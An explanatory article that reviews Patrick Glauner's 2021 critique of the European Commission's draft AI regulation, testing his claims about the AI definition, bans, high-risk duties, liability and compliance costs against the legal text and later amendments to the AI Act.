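# Patrick Glauner's 2021 assessment of the European Commission's proposed AI regulation

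## The 2021 proposal and Glauner's paper

*An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) is a short paper by Patrick Glauner, a professor of artificial intelligence at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Bavaria. It assesses the draft law on AI that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021. Glauner argued that the EU did not need such a law because existing rules already covered the dangerous uses of AI. He also argued that the law would make it almost impossible to develop or use AI in fields such as healthcare in the EU, which would benefit Chinese and American companies. He had first made this case on 6 May 2021, as an invited expert before members of the German and French parliaments.

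In the EU, only the Commission can propose laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and adopt them. They adopted the AI proposal in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. Glauner assessed the April 2021 text, which differs in places from the final law.

### How the proposal worked

Before proposing the regulation, the Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and held a public consultation on it, which drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft, a large majority of respondents saw gaps in the law or wanted new legislation. Several warned against duplication, conflicting obligations and overregulation, and respondents mostly asked for a narrow, clear definition of AI, so the Commission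 had heard Glauner's main complaints before he made them.

Commission officials compared several options, from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the others. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on its assessment of the proposal after a meeting in December 2020. The Board gave a positive opinion in March 2021, after the Commission had substantially revised the assessment.

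The European Audiovisual Observatory counted 108 pages and 85 articles in the draft. The Commission defined an AI system roughly as software built with any of the techniques on an attached list, and sorted these systems by the risk of their use. It proposed to ban a few practices in the top risk category: certain kinds of harmful manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

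The proposal placed high-risk systems in the tier below the banned ones, and companies could sell and use them only if the systems met set requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check before sale, such as a medical device, or if it served a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment or border control.

Most of the duties fell on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before sale, the provider had to:

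- set up a risk management process for the whole life of the system;
- use training and test data of adequate quality;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give users instructions and design the system so that people could oversee it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The system then had to pass a conformity assessment, which checked that it met these requirements. Once it passed, the provider could attach the CE mark, which toys and lifts also carry, and sell the system across the EU. Providers also had to register stand-alone high-risk systems in a public EU database. After the sale, the provider had to keep monitoring the system and tell the authorities about serious incidents, recalls, and malfunctions that breached fundamental rights obligations.

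The burden depends heavily on who carries out the check. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced the scheme to EU product safety law, under which manufacturers do most of the assessing themselves. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems could also assess their own systems. Outside certifiers, which EU law calls notified bodies, were involved mainly in remote biometric identification and in products whose own rules already required outside certification. Medicines, by contrast, need a public authority's approval before anyone may sell them.

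Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also expected much of the real rule-making to happen later, in the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that followed those bodies' technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law, but the Commission did not expect the standards before 2024 or 2025. So in May 2021 nobody could know in detail what compliance would take, and both Glauner's statements about the burden and the Commission's assurances that it would be modest were forecasts.

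The proposal imposed transparency duties on a few kinds of system, in addition to the other requirements if the system was also high-risk. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, when a system was detecting their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and when a realistic image or video was a deepfake. The Commission proposed no binding rules for everything else. A slide by Orssich (2021), a Commission official who presented the draft in June of that year, is headed "Most AI systems will not be high-risk". The European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), likewise placed the vast majority of systems in the group with no binding rules, giving spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples.

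National market surveillance authorities would enforce the rules, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate their work. The Commission also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop or test systems under a regulator's supervision.

Glauner's central objection concerns the proposal's use of horizontal rather than vertical regulation. Horizontal regulation sets the same rules for a technology across all sectors. Vertical regulation covers one sector or use, such as medical devices or aviation, regardless of the technology involved. The Commission called its approach horizontal, and the requirements were the same for a hiring tool and a surgical robot. But whether they applied depended on the system's purpose, and the Commission fitted them to existing vertical laws in two ways. For machinery, toys and medical devices, the existing product checks would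 also cover the AI requirements. The draft would not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the Commission would only have to take the requirements into account when it later wrote detailed rules under those sectors' own laws.

### The hearing of 6 May 2021

Fifteen days after the draft appeared, the European affairs committees of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, and of the French National Assembly held a two-hour joint session on AI. Sabine Thillaye, who headed the French committee, chaired it. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 189* (2021), lists four experts, two from each side.

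The French side consisted of Antoine Bordes, the director of Facebook's AI research laboratory in Paris, and Raja Chatila, a professor of AI, robotics and ethics at Sorbonne University. Chatila belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had set up this group of 52 experts in 2018 and had derived the draft's requirements for high-risk systems from its ethics guidelines. The German side consisted of Glauner and Irina Orssich, the official with the slides, who worked in the Commission's department for digital policy. Chatila and Orssich therefore both came from bodies that had shaped the draft.

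The record links to a video but has no transcript. Glauner's university, the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, summarized his contribution the same day in a press release, *Deggendorf expertise in demand in the Bundestag* (2021). He told the members of parliament that AI should not have its own law, since existing laws and standards covered almost all safety-critical uses (those where a failure can injure people). He also asked for a European technology programme modelled on Bavaria's.

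### From written statement to book chapter

Glauner had also given the committees a written statement in German, which he put on his website. On 26 May 2021, twenty days after the hearing, he posted the English paper as a preprint. He never posted a revised version. The preprint included a notice that it would appear as a book chapter, and Springer published it under the same title in October 2022, as chapter 7 of *The Future Circle of Healthcare*, edited by Sepehr Ehsani, Glauner and two others. The book's subject helps to explain why healthcare is the paper's usual example of an application at risk, although the proposed regulation also covered policing, hiring and schools. Springer made four of the book's chapters free to read, but not Glauner's, so only the preprint is open to everyone.

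### Glauner's professional position

Glauner is a computer scientist, not a lawyer, with a master's degree in machine learning from Imperial College London and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Luxembourg. He became a full professor at Deggendorf at 30. Before that, he was a fellow at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and worked on AI at the Krones Group and Alexander Thamm GmbH.

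He also has a business interest in the subject, which he partly discloses. Glauner states in the preprint's first footnote that he advises companies on AI, helping them define strategies, build and run applications, and train staff, but he does not name a firm. The Deggendorf Institute of Technology's *DigiHealthDay Speaker* biography from the same year lists him as founder and chief executive of skyrocket.ai GmbH, an AI consultancy. He was also advising governments by the time of *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Glauner, 2026), a statement to the Bundestag in which he still wanted the EU to question the AI Act fundamentally.

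His link to the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents AI companies, bears more directly on the paper. According to the university's press release, he was deputy head of the association's Bavarian group. In the preprint he cites the association's position paper to support his view that lawmakers should apply existing rules for each use and adapt them where necessary, but he does not mention his post. He was still linked to the association in September 2022, when, according to the Bundestag, he took the place of its managing director, Daniel Abbou, at a digital committee hearing on the same draft. Abbou (2022) starts his written submission for that hearing, *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act*, from the same complaint as Glauner's analysis, that AI has no generally accepted definition.

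Glauner's consulting work and his post in a trade association affect how much weight his supporting citations deserve. They do not make his argument wrong, and a consultant might even earn money from a complicated law. On whether AI needs its own horizontal law, he cites two bodies, the association in which he held office and Bitkom, the federation of German digital companies. Bitkom's paper dates from April 2020, a year before the draft regulation existed.

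### The argument

Glauner's case runs as follows.

1. AI has no exact and accepted definition, and the one in the draft is so broad that almost all software would count as AI.
2. Existing laws and standards, most of them vertical, already cover nearly all safety-critical uses, so a horizontal law for AI is unnecessary.
3. The bans and the high-risk class are vague and overlap with other laws, which leaves companies uncertain and may subject them to double or contradictory requirements.
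4. The duties for high-risk systems are comparable to those for running a nuclear power plant or developing an aircraft, and are therefore disproportionate.
5. As a result, companies would find it almost impossible to develop or use safety-critical AI in the EU.
6. Large American and Chinese corporations would grow stronger at the expense of European companies, much as the big US cloud providers did under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

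He makes some of these claims more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, he writes that the regulation is "actually not needed". In the conclusions, he allows for "possibly a few novel use cases" that existing law misses, and elsewhere in the paper he says that new rules should deal with just those cases. The milder version is much easier to defend, but it leaves room for a law, and the dispute is then about how many such cases there are. In the press release, he also warned that using or developing AI in general would become significantly harder or even impossible, whereas in the paper he applies "almost impossible" to safety-critical areas.

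Glauner offers thin support for each step, mostly short examples and comparisons, as one might expect in a text that grew out of two hours of oral evidence. His 13 references include five press articles, two position papers from industry associations and two of his own texts, but no legal scholarship. He mentions existing regulation in healthcare, aviation and nuclear power but does not examine any particular law to show what it already requires of software. He thanks Tobias Manthey of the company EvoTegra for the discussion of high-risk applications.

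As well as objecting that the draft goes too far, Glauner thinks the Commission neglected liability, transitional arrangements, military applications and social networks. He sees a realistic danger of AI influencing society on social networks, and says the Commission had toned down earlier drafts on this point. The Commission had deliberately excluded systems for exclusively military purposes in Article 2 and left liability to separate initiatives. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments on the draft, reproduces Article 2.

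Glauner wanted public investment instead of the regulation: AI training across Europe, better-targeted funding for joint projects between universities and companies, and a top AI research institution similar to CERN. His model was the Bavarian state government's Hightech Agenda. The projects he praised under it included a partnership between his own institute and EVOMECS, a start-up working on AI-based production planning.

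## What would count as AI, as banned and as high-risk

Glauner first objects that the Commission defines AI too broadly. The definition determines which systems the law can cover, and the lists of banned and high-risk uses largely determine which of those systems carry duties. He focuses more on the definition, although the lists matter more to companies.

### Software that computes a mean

Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal set two conditions. The first was that the developer had used at least one technique from Annex I, which had three groups:

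- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply knowledge that human specialists have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

The second condition was that the software could pursue objectives people had set and produce outputs like "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing the environments they interact with".

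Glauner quotes both conditions but argues only from the first. He concludes that the proposal classifies any software that computes the mean of some numbers as AI, because computing a mean is a statistical procedure. He is right about Annex I, since its third group had no minimum level of complexity and so included even a mean.

The second condition is harder to apply. A program that prints the average mark of a school class describes marks that teachers have already given. It does not predict, recommend or decide. One could call the average "content", but it would still have to influence some environment. But a shop's program that averages last month's sales and orders that much stock both predicts and decides. The same arithmetic could therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on what the program did with the result. Glauner's claim is too strong as stated, but the second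 condition would exclude little business software, since most of it exists to influence something.

Some governments had similar worries. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a table of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, Ireland warned that the definition might cover ordinary automated processes. Italy proposed a narrower definition in the Council of the European Union's working paper, limiting AI to software "based on machine learning or self-running algorithms".

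Even if the shop's program had counted as AI, its provider would have had no duties under the draft, because ordering stock was neither a banned nor a high-risk use, and the program was not a chatbot, an emotion detector or a deepfake generator. Glauner writes that "unforeseeable risks would arise for every company" that uses or develops any kind of software. The definition alone does not support this claim. A company would have had to check whether its software served a listed purpose, which takes some time and perhaps a lawyer, but for most software it would have had to do nothing more.

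The broad definition mattered more when simple software did serve a purpose on the Commission's high-risk list. For example, the list included admission to education, so the developer of a program that ranks university applicants by average grade might have had to meet all the documentation, testing and monitoring requirements, even though anyone can do that calculation on paper. Glauner does not use such an example, though it would have supported his argument better than the calculation of a mean with no stated purpose.

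Whether such a result is absurd depends on the law's purpose. A crude formula that wrongly rejects an applicant does as much damage as a neural network that makes the same mistake. Glauner comes close to this view when he argues that new prohibitions should cover harmful uses "without any reference to AI", because companies might achieve the same thing by other means. A law based on that principle could also cover the ranking program.

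### From a list of techniques to "inference"

The Parliament and the Council dropped the list of techniques. The final definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments.

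The definition depends mostly on the word "infers", which the legislators explained in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, one of the paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They separate AI from simpler traditional software and exclude systems that only execute rules people have written. They add that inference goes beyond "basic data processing" because it makes learning, reasoning or modelling possible. They still name machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but no longer mention statistics.

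The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines exclude software that calculates a population average from a survey and dashboards that show average sales per region. They also exclude programs that use an average to predict, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, or one that estimates how long a customer support request will take from the mean of past ones. Glauner's example of an average therefore falls outside the definition, whether the average only describes data or is used to predict.

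The Commission's reasons are less convincing than its examples. It concedes that the simplest predictors may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance, which Article 3(1) does not mention. It also treats a system's long and established use as a sign that it does only basic data processing, so a technique might in principle stop counting as AI after enough years of use.

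Some of the guidance is hard to reconcile:

- **Expert systems.** The legislators exclude systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The Commission nevertheless counts early medical expert systems as AI, although their developers encoded the knowledge of doctors, and later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".
- **Search.** The Commission lists search and optimisation among the AI techniques, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves with the classical minimax method.
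- **Regression.** It excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". One can read this as excluding all regression models, or only those that speed up some other calculation.

The last ambiguity matters in practice because lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

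The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected within a day of the first publication, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna who had been involved in the early work on the law, was harsher in an early 2026 press briefing transcribed by the Science Media Center. She called the definition completely unclear and said the guidelines had made matters worse, because they constantly contradict themselves and mix up different questions, and that lobbying had clearly influenced them. The legislators had modelled the definition on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which in her view had never designed it to set the scope of a law.

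Glauner, who was on the same panel, agreed. He said computer scientists would never have come up with such a definition, and that a legal commentary he had contributed to has twenty or thirty pages on those few lines. Wendehorst's agreement is more persuasive than another critic's would be, because she supports the risk-based approach and rejects the claim that the Act makes AI development in Europe impossible.

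In 2021 Glauner objected that the definition covered nearly everything, but by 2026 both experts were objecting that nobody could tell what its limits were. This uncertainty has limited effects for most companies, because the European Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. It matters mostly for simple models in sensitive uses such as lending.

Glauner also found the draft definition too narrow in one respect. It defined an AI system as software, so he pointed out in a footnote that AI built purely in hardware would escape it. Italy raised the same problem in the Council of the European Union's working paper, giving the example of a specialised chip that performs biometric recognition entirely in its circuits. The new term "machine-based" seems to close the gap. The Commission's guidelines count processors and memory as parts of the machine, and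 extend the term to quantum computers and even to biological systems that provide computing capacity. The Commission does not specifically discuss hardware-only AI, but it would be odd to exclude it from a term that broad.

### The bans

Glauner calls the prohibitions in Article 5 very broad and says they leave everyone uncertain. His one example, again in a footnote, is that running a search engine on a potentially unrepresentative database could be illegal because of the possible impact of its results.

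The ban he cites does not support this. Article 5(1)(a) of the draft covered only systems that used subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness in order to materially distort that person's behaviour, and that caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. Commission officials presenting the draft illustrated the ban with an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers stay at the wheel for longer than is safe. An unrepresentative database is a flaw in the data, and skewed search results do not bypass anyone's consciousness.

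The final Act widens this ban. It also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and no longer requires an intent to distort behaviour, although the harm must now be significant. Poor data alone would still not bring a system under the ban.

Glauner's general complaint about vagueness is stronger than his example. The draft did not define "psychological harm" or specify how much influence on behaviour was material, so the developer of a habit-forming app might reasonably have been unsure what was prohibited. Glauner proposed naming specific prohibited uses, and lawmakers did more of this in 2024, when they added bans on, among other things, indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases and inferring emotions at work or in schools.

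The 2026 amendments add two bans to the existing eight, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In the wording reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), one covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans target concrete uses of the kind Glauner asked for, but they still apply only to AI.

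### The high-risk list

Glauner also calls the definition of high-risk applications in Article 6 "very broad" and asks for concrete use cases instead. Article 6 refers to such a list in Annex III, but Glauner mentions neither the annex nor any list of uses. In 2021 the list had 21 entries in eight areas. The version in the Council of the European Union's working paper includes software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness, decides who gets public benefits, sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, or works as a lie detector for the police.

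Some entries were still broad. One covered AI for allocating tasks to workers, which might include a simple shift planner. The draft also classed any system that its provider intended for a purpose listed in Annex III as high-risk, however little the system contributed to the outcome.

The Parliament and the Council dealt with that problem in Article 6(3). Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

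- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- it detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it only prepares an assessment, for example by translating documents.

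The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as work performance or finances. Most software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers does this, so it rarely qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system.

The exemption addresses part of Glauner's complaint about breadth but adds new terms to interpret. The legislators told the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. In September 2026, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred companies to a draft.

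The high-risk list in Annex III has grown to 25 entries in the amended law, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The additions include software for detecting cheating in exams and software for pricing life and health insurance.

Article 6 also classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an outside check. Glauner objected that the Commission had not explained what "safe" meant or how anyone could establish safety when many machine learning methods have statistical uncertainty built in. The draft did define a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. It required providers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, as manufacturers of other products do, but it did not require error-free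 systems. Providers had no agreed measure of what was appropriate, however, so his objection is valid on that point.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. For example, AI that a manufacturer uses solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### Liability, transition, the military and social networks

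Glauner thought the Commission had neglected four subjects. He gives three of them (liability, transitional arrangements and military applications) one line each and does not say what rules he wanted for them.

Glauner was right that the draft had no rules on liability. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to show that a provider's fault had caused their harm. The member states and the Parliament did not agree on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

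A new Product Liability Directive passed in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even without fault. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, so a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can use it. It does not cover discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program has to rely on other laws.

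Glauner's criticism about transitional rules was weaker, because the draft had them. Under Article 83, high-risk systems already on the market would have had to comply only if their design or intended purpose later changed significantly. Under Article 85, most of the regulation would have applied two years after it entered into force. The final Act kept protection for existing systems in Article 111(2). If Glauner meant that the transition was inadequate, he was partly right, because two years turned out to be too short for the high-risk rules and the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

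In November 2021 the Council of the EU added national security to the exclusion of military systems in Article 2(3), and the final Act excludes both. The legislators give two reasons in recital 24, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces: national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and public international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so an army's system comes under the Act if it later serves the police or a civilian body, as the copy of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. Glauner identified a real limit of the law, but an EU regulation on product safety was an unlikely place to remove it.

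The draft had no specific rules for social networks, but the Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act four months earlier. The EU adopted that act in 2022. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections and public debate, including through the algorithms that choose what users see. The act is the kind of vertical law Glauner generally prefers, though he does not mention the proposal. In 2023 the Parliament voted to put the recommendation systems of the largest social networks on the AI Act's high-risk list, but negotiators removed them. The final list does include AI for influencing an election or how people vote.

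### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, the largest addition to the law, were on neither the Commission's list nor Glauner's. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write text, analyse data and produce program code for almost any customer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission published its draft. Wendehorst said in the Science Media Center briefing that the draft had not been sufficiently adapted to generative AI and that lawmakers then made makeshift repairs.

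The draft classified a system's risk largely by the purpose its provider intended, which was difficult to apply to general-purpose models because their developers may have no particular purpose in mind. The legislators therefore added a separate chapter that covers these models whatever their later use. Since August 2025 developers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, such as help with building weapons, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these rules, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems.

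General-purpose models are also a problem for Glauner's preference for vertical (sector-specific) rules. A medical regulator can set conditions for a diagnostic tool built on such a model, but it has much less power over the company that trained the model. That company may not make medical products, and it may sell the same model to banks, schools and software developers.

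## Existing law, high-risk duties and the cost to small firms

Glauner argues against a horizontal law by starting from the existing vertical rules, which mostly apply regardless of whether a function runs in hardware or software. AI is usually a small part of a larger system. He argues that if a second law covers that part in every field, the requirements may duplicate or contradict each other, and people will dispute who is responsible for what.

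The European Commission had considered a sectoral, "ad-hoc" approach as one option in its impact assessment. It reported that respondents to its consultation also wanted risks judged sector by sector and case by case. The Commission chose a horizontal law partly because some member states were already considering national AI rules, which could have split the EU market.

### Harms outside product safety law

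Glauner's claim is largely right for the safety-critical uses he makes it about. In 2021 no company could legally sell a surgical robot or an autopilot in the EU without passing strict checks, whatever software was inside. But the stand-alone systems on the Commission's high-risk list mostly threatened people's rights rather than their physical safety. Product safety law does not help women if a program that ranks job applicants has learned from a company's past hiring decisions to mark them down.

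EU directives already prohibit discrimination at work, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling supports Glauner's argument because it shows that a 2016 law covers a use the Commission had put on its high-risk list.

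However, these laws mostly work after the damage is done. A rejected applicant has to suspect the software and then find evidence. The 2021 proposal required the provider to examine its training data for possible bias before selling the system. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights could demand the documentation and, if that was not enough, ask for a technical test of the system. This is the best reply to Glauner, but he does not address it, and he mentions neither hiring nor discrimination in his paper.

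The reply justifies new rules, but they need not apply across all sectors. New York City passed a law in 2021 that covers only automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must have these tools audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. The argument for a single law is that the same faults, such as skewed data and missing records, occur in hiring, lending and policing, and that lawmakers would need many years to fix them one sector at a time.

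Glauner's only example of double regulation is automated lending, for which he cites a newspaper article. The Commission had tried to avoid this overlap. Banks could use their existing internal governance to meet the requirement for a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping), and the AI check would form part of ordinary banking supervision. These concessions covered only regulated banks, so a software company that sold them a scoring model would have had to go through the AI procedure itself.

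Glauner's argument about blurred responsibility is stronger. The draft left supervision of AI in products to the existing product authorities and supervision of AI in banks to financial regulators. For police systems, each country could choose between its data protection authority and the body that already supervised the police. The provider of a hiring tool might have had to answer to a new AI authority as well as the data protection authority and an equality body.

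### Software that reads scans

Healthcare is Glauner's main example. Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist. The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, the day Glauner posted his preprint. It puts software that informs a diagnosis in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body has to check the manufacturer's work before a product in class IIa or above can be sold.

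The 2021 proposal would have changed the company's duties as follows.

| Duty | Medical device rules | Effect of the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Full system required | Extra procedures, such as for data management |
| Technical documentation | Required | AI details added to the same file |
| Clinical evidence | Required | No change |
| Outside check | By a notified body | The same body also checks the AI requirements |
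| Training data | No detailed rules | Quality standards and a search for bias |
| Logs and human oversight | General rules on software and safe use | Automatic logs, and a way for the doctor to override the result |
| Registration | In the EU's medical device database | No second registration |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents | Only breaches of fundamental rights obligations added |

Glauner bases his complaint about high-risk duties on Articles 11 (documentation), 60 (registration) and 62 (incident reports). For software that reads medical scans, Article 11 adds to a file the company must write anyway. Article 60 does not apply, since only stand-alone systems from the high-risk list had to be registered in the new database. The Commission had narrowed the Article 62 duty for medical devices.

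The main new work was in Article 10, which Glauner does not mention. It required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody could have met this requirement if it were taken literally. Radiologists, for example, often disagree about the same scan, so any large collection of labelled scans contains mistakes. A company that broke the requirement risked the draft's highest fine, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. Glauner's word "unfulfillable" fits Article 10 better than it fits the articles he names. Legislators later softened the requirement, so data need to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

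The overlap could still cause delays. A medical notified body could check the AI requirements only after showing that it had staff who understood AI, and the Commission expected these bodies to need time to build capacity. If software kept learning after sale, the company could describe the planned changes in advance and would need a new assessment only if the program changed substantially in some other way.

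### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Glauner compares the high-risk duties to those for operating a nuclear power plant or developing an aircraft. They do share some requirements, including documentation, monitoring during use and incident reports. The draft gave providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident and made them keep their documentation for ten years.

The comparison fails because a nuclear operator needs a licence from the state and an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the aviation authority for each type of aircraft, while the draft let providers in seven of the eight areas on the high-risk list assess their own systems. These included software for hiring, exams, credit, public benefits and border control. Even in the eighth area, biometric identification, a provider that had fully applied the official technical standards could choose to do its own assessment.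 The draft also had no demands comparable to those of DO-178C, the standard developers normally follow for software whose failure could crash an aircraft. Under DO-178C, they trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition in it.

Many legal scholars thought this too lenient. Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, accused the Commission of "undue faith" in conformity assessment and asked for more independent checks before sale. They particularly objected to letting providers decide which remaining risks were acceptable. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, were friendlier to the draft but also wanted stronger safeguards around internal checks. They asked lawmakers to replace vague concepts with verifiable criteria, which would have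 helped companies too.

### Data access and sandboxes

Article 64 gave market surveillance authorities full access, including remote access, to a provider's training, validation and testing data. They could also get access to source code if they needed it to check compliance and gave reasons. Glauner writes that the Commission would have to bring the AI expertise of all companies, universities and experts into the authorities to carry this out, and invest "hundreds of billions of euros" in infrastructure. He gives no source or calculation. The EU's budget for 2021 was about €165 billion.

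The Commission's forecast was much lower. It budgeted €9.85 million at EU level up to 2027 and ten posts, and it expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff. Even with 25 people in each of the 27 countries, at a generous €100,000 each, the national authorities would cost less than €70 million a year. Glauner seems to have assumed that authorities would need the capacity to examine every system, and perhaps even to rebuild it. Article 64 let them inspect particular systems, which they could do on the provider's own computers.

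The Commission probably did too little to ensure that regulators could enforce the rules. Smuha and colleagues warned in 2021 that the draft did not ensure adequate staff and funding for national authorities. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that staff and budget shortages had hampered enforcement, and that the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people.

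The draft did give authorities broad access powers, which legislators later narrowed. Under the final Act, an authority can ask for source code only after tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

Glauner also reads Article 53, on regulatory sandboxes, as requiring companies to share all their intellectual property in data and AI with the authorities, but the article contains no such requirement. Sandbox testing would last for a limited time and follow an agreed plan. Companies would apply to take part, so a company worried about its secrets could stay out. Supervisors would probably see confidential material, and the draft left the detailed terms to later rules. However, Article 70 required authorities to protect trade secrets and source code.

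Glauner more reasonably asks who pays if outsiders obtain a company's secrets through a sandbox. Article 53 made participants liable for harm that their experiments caused to others, but it did not cover harm to the participants themselves from a leak.

### What compliance would cost

Glauner argues that large American cloud companies could afford to comply with the GDPR. He does not estimate what it would cost a company to comply with the AI proposal, and he does not analyze small firms separately.

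The Commission published cost estimates for an example high-risk system worth about €170,000. It expected the provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, together between 5% and 9% of the system's value. It expected the company or authority using the system to spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These numbers are based on a study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They divided each requirement into tasks, estimated the working time for each and multiplied it by a wage. For a company that had done none of this work before, they put the cost at about €29,000, or 17% of the system's value. The Commission reached a lower figure because it counted oversight as the user's cost and assumed that careful developers already do much of the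 rest.

Renda and colleagues also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. This is far more than all the other items combined, and the Commission's figure of €6,000 to €7,000 clearly does not include it.

In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, published a much higher estimate. He expected the law to cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and to reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He estimated that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit, which implies a profit margin of 10%. The €400,000 is almost exactly the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining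 it for a year.

Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who co-wrote the study, replied that September. They pointed out that the 17% was a worst case and applied only to high-risk systems. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that such systems make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. If the share is 10%, an overhead of 17% on those systems adds 1.7% to total spending on AI, so Mueller's figure for the whole economy is much too high.

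His figure for the small firm is harder to dismiss. A start-up that builds a single hiring tool and has no quality management system would have to create one, although the draft let it do so in proportion to its size. Medical device companies, which Glauner worried about most, already need such a system under their own rules, so the largest cost in these estimates would fall least on them.

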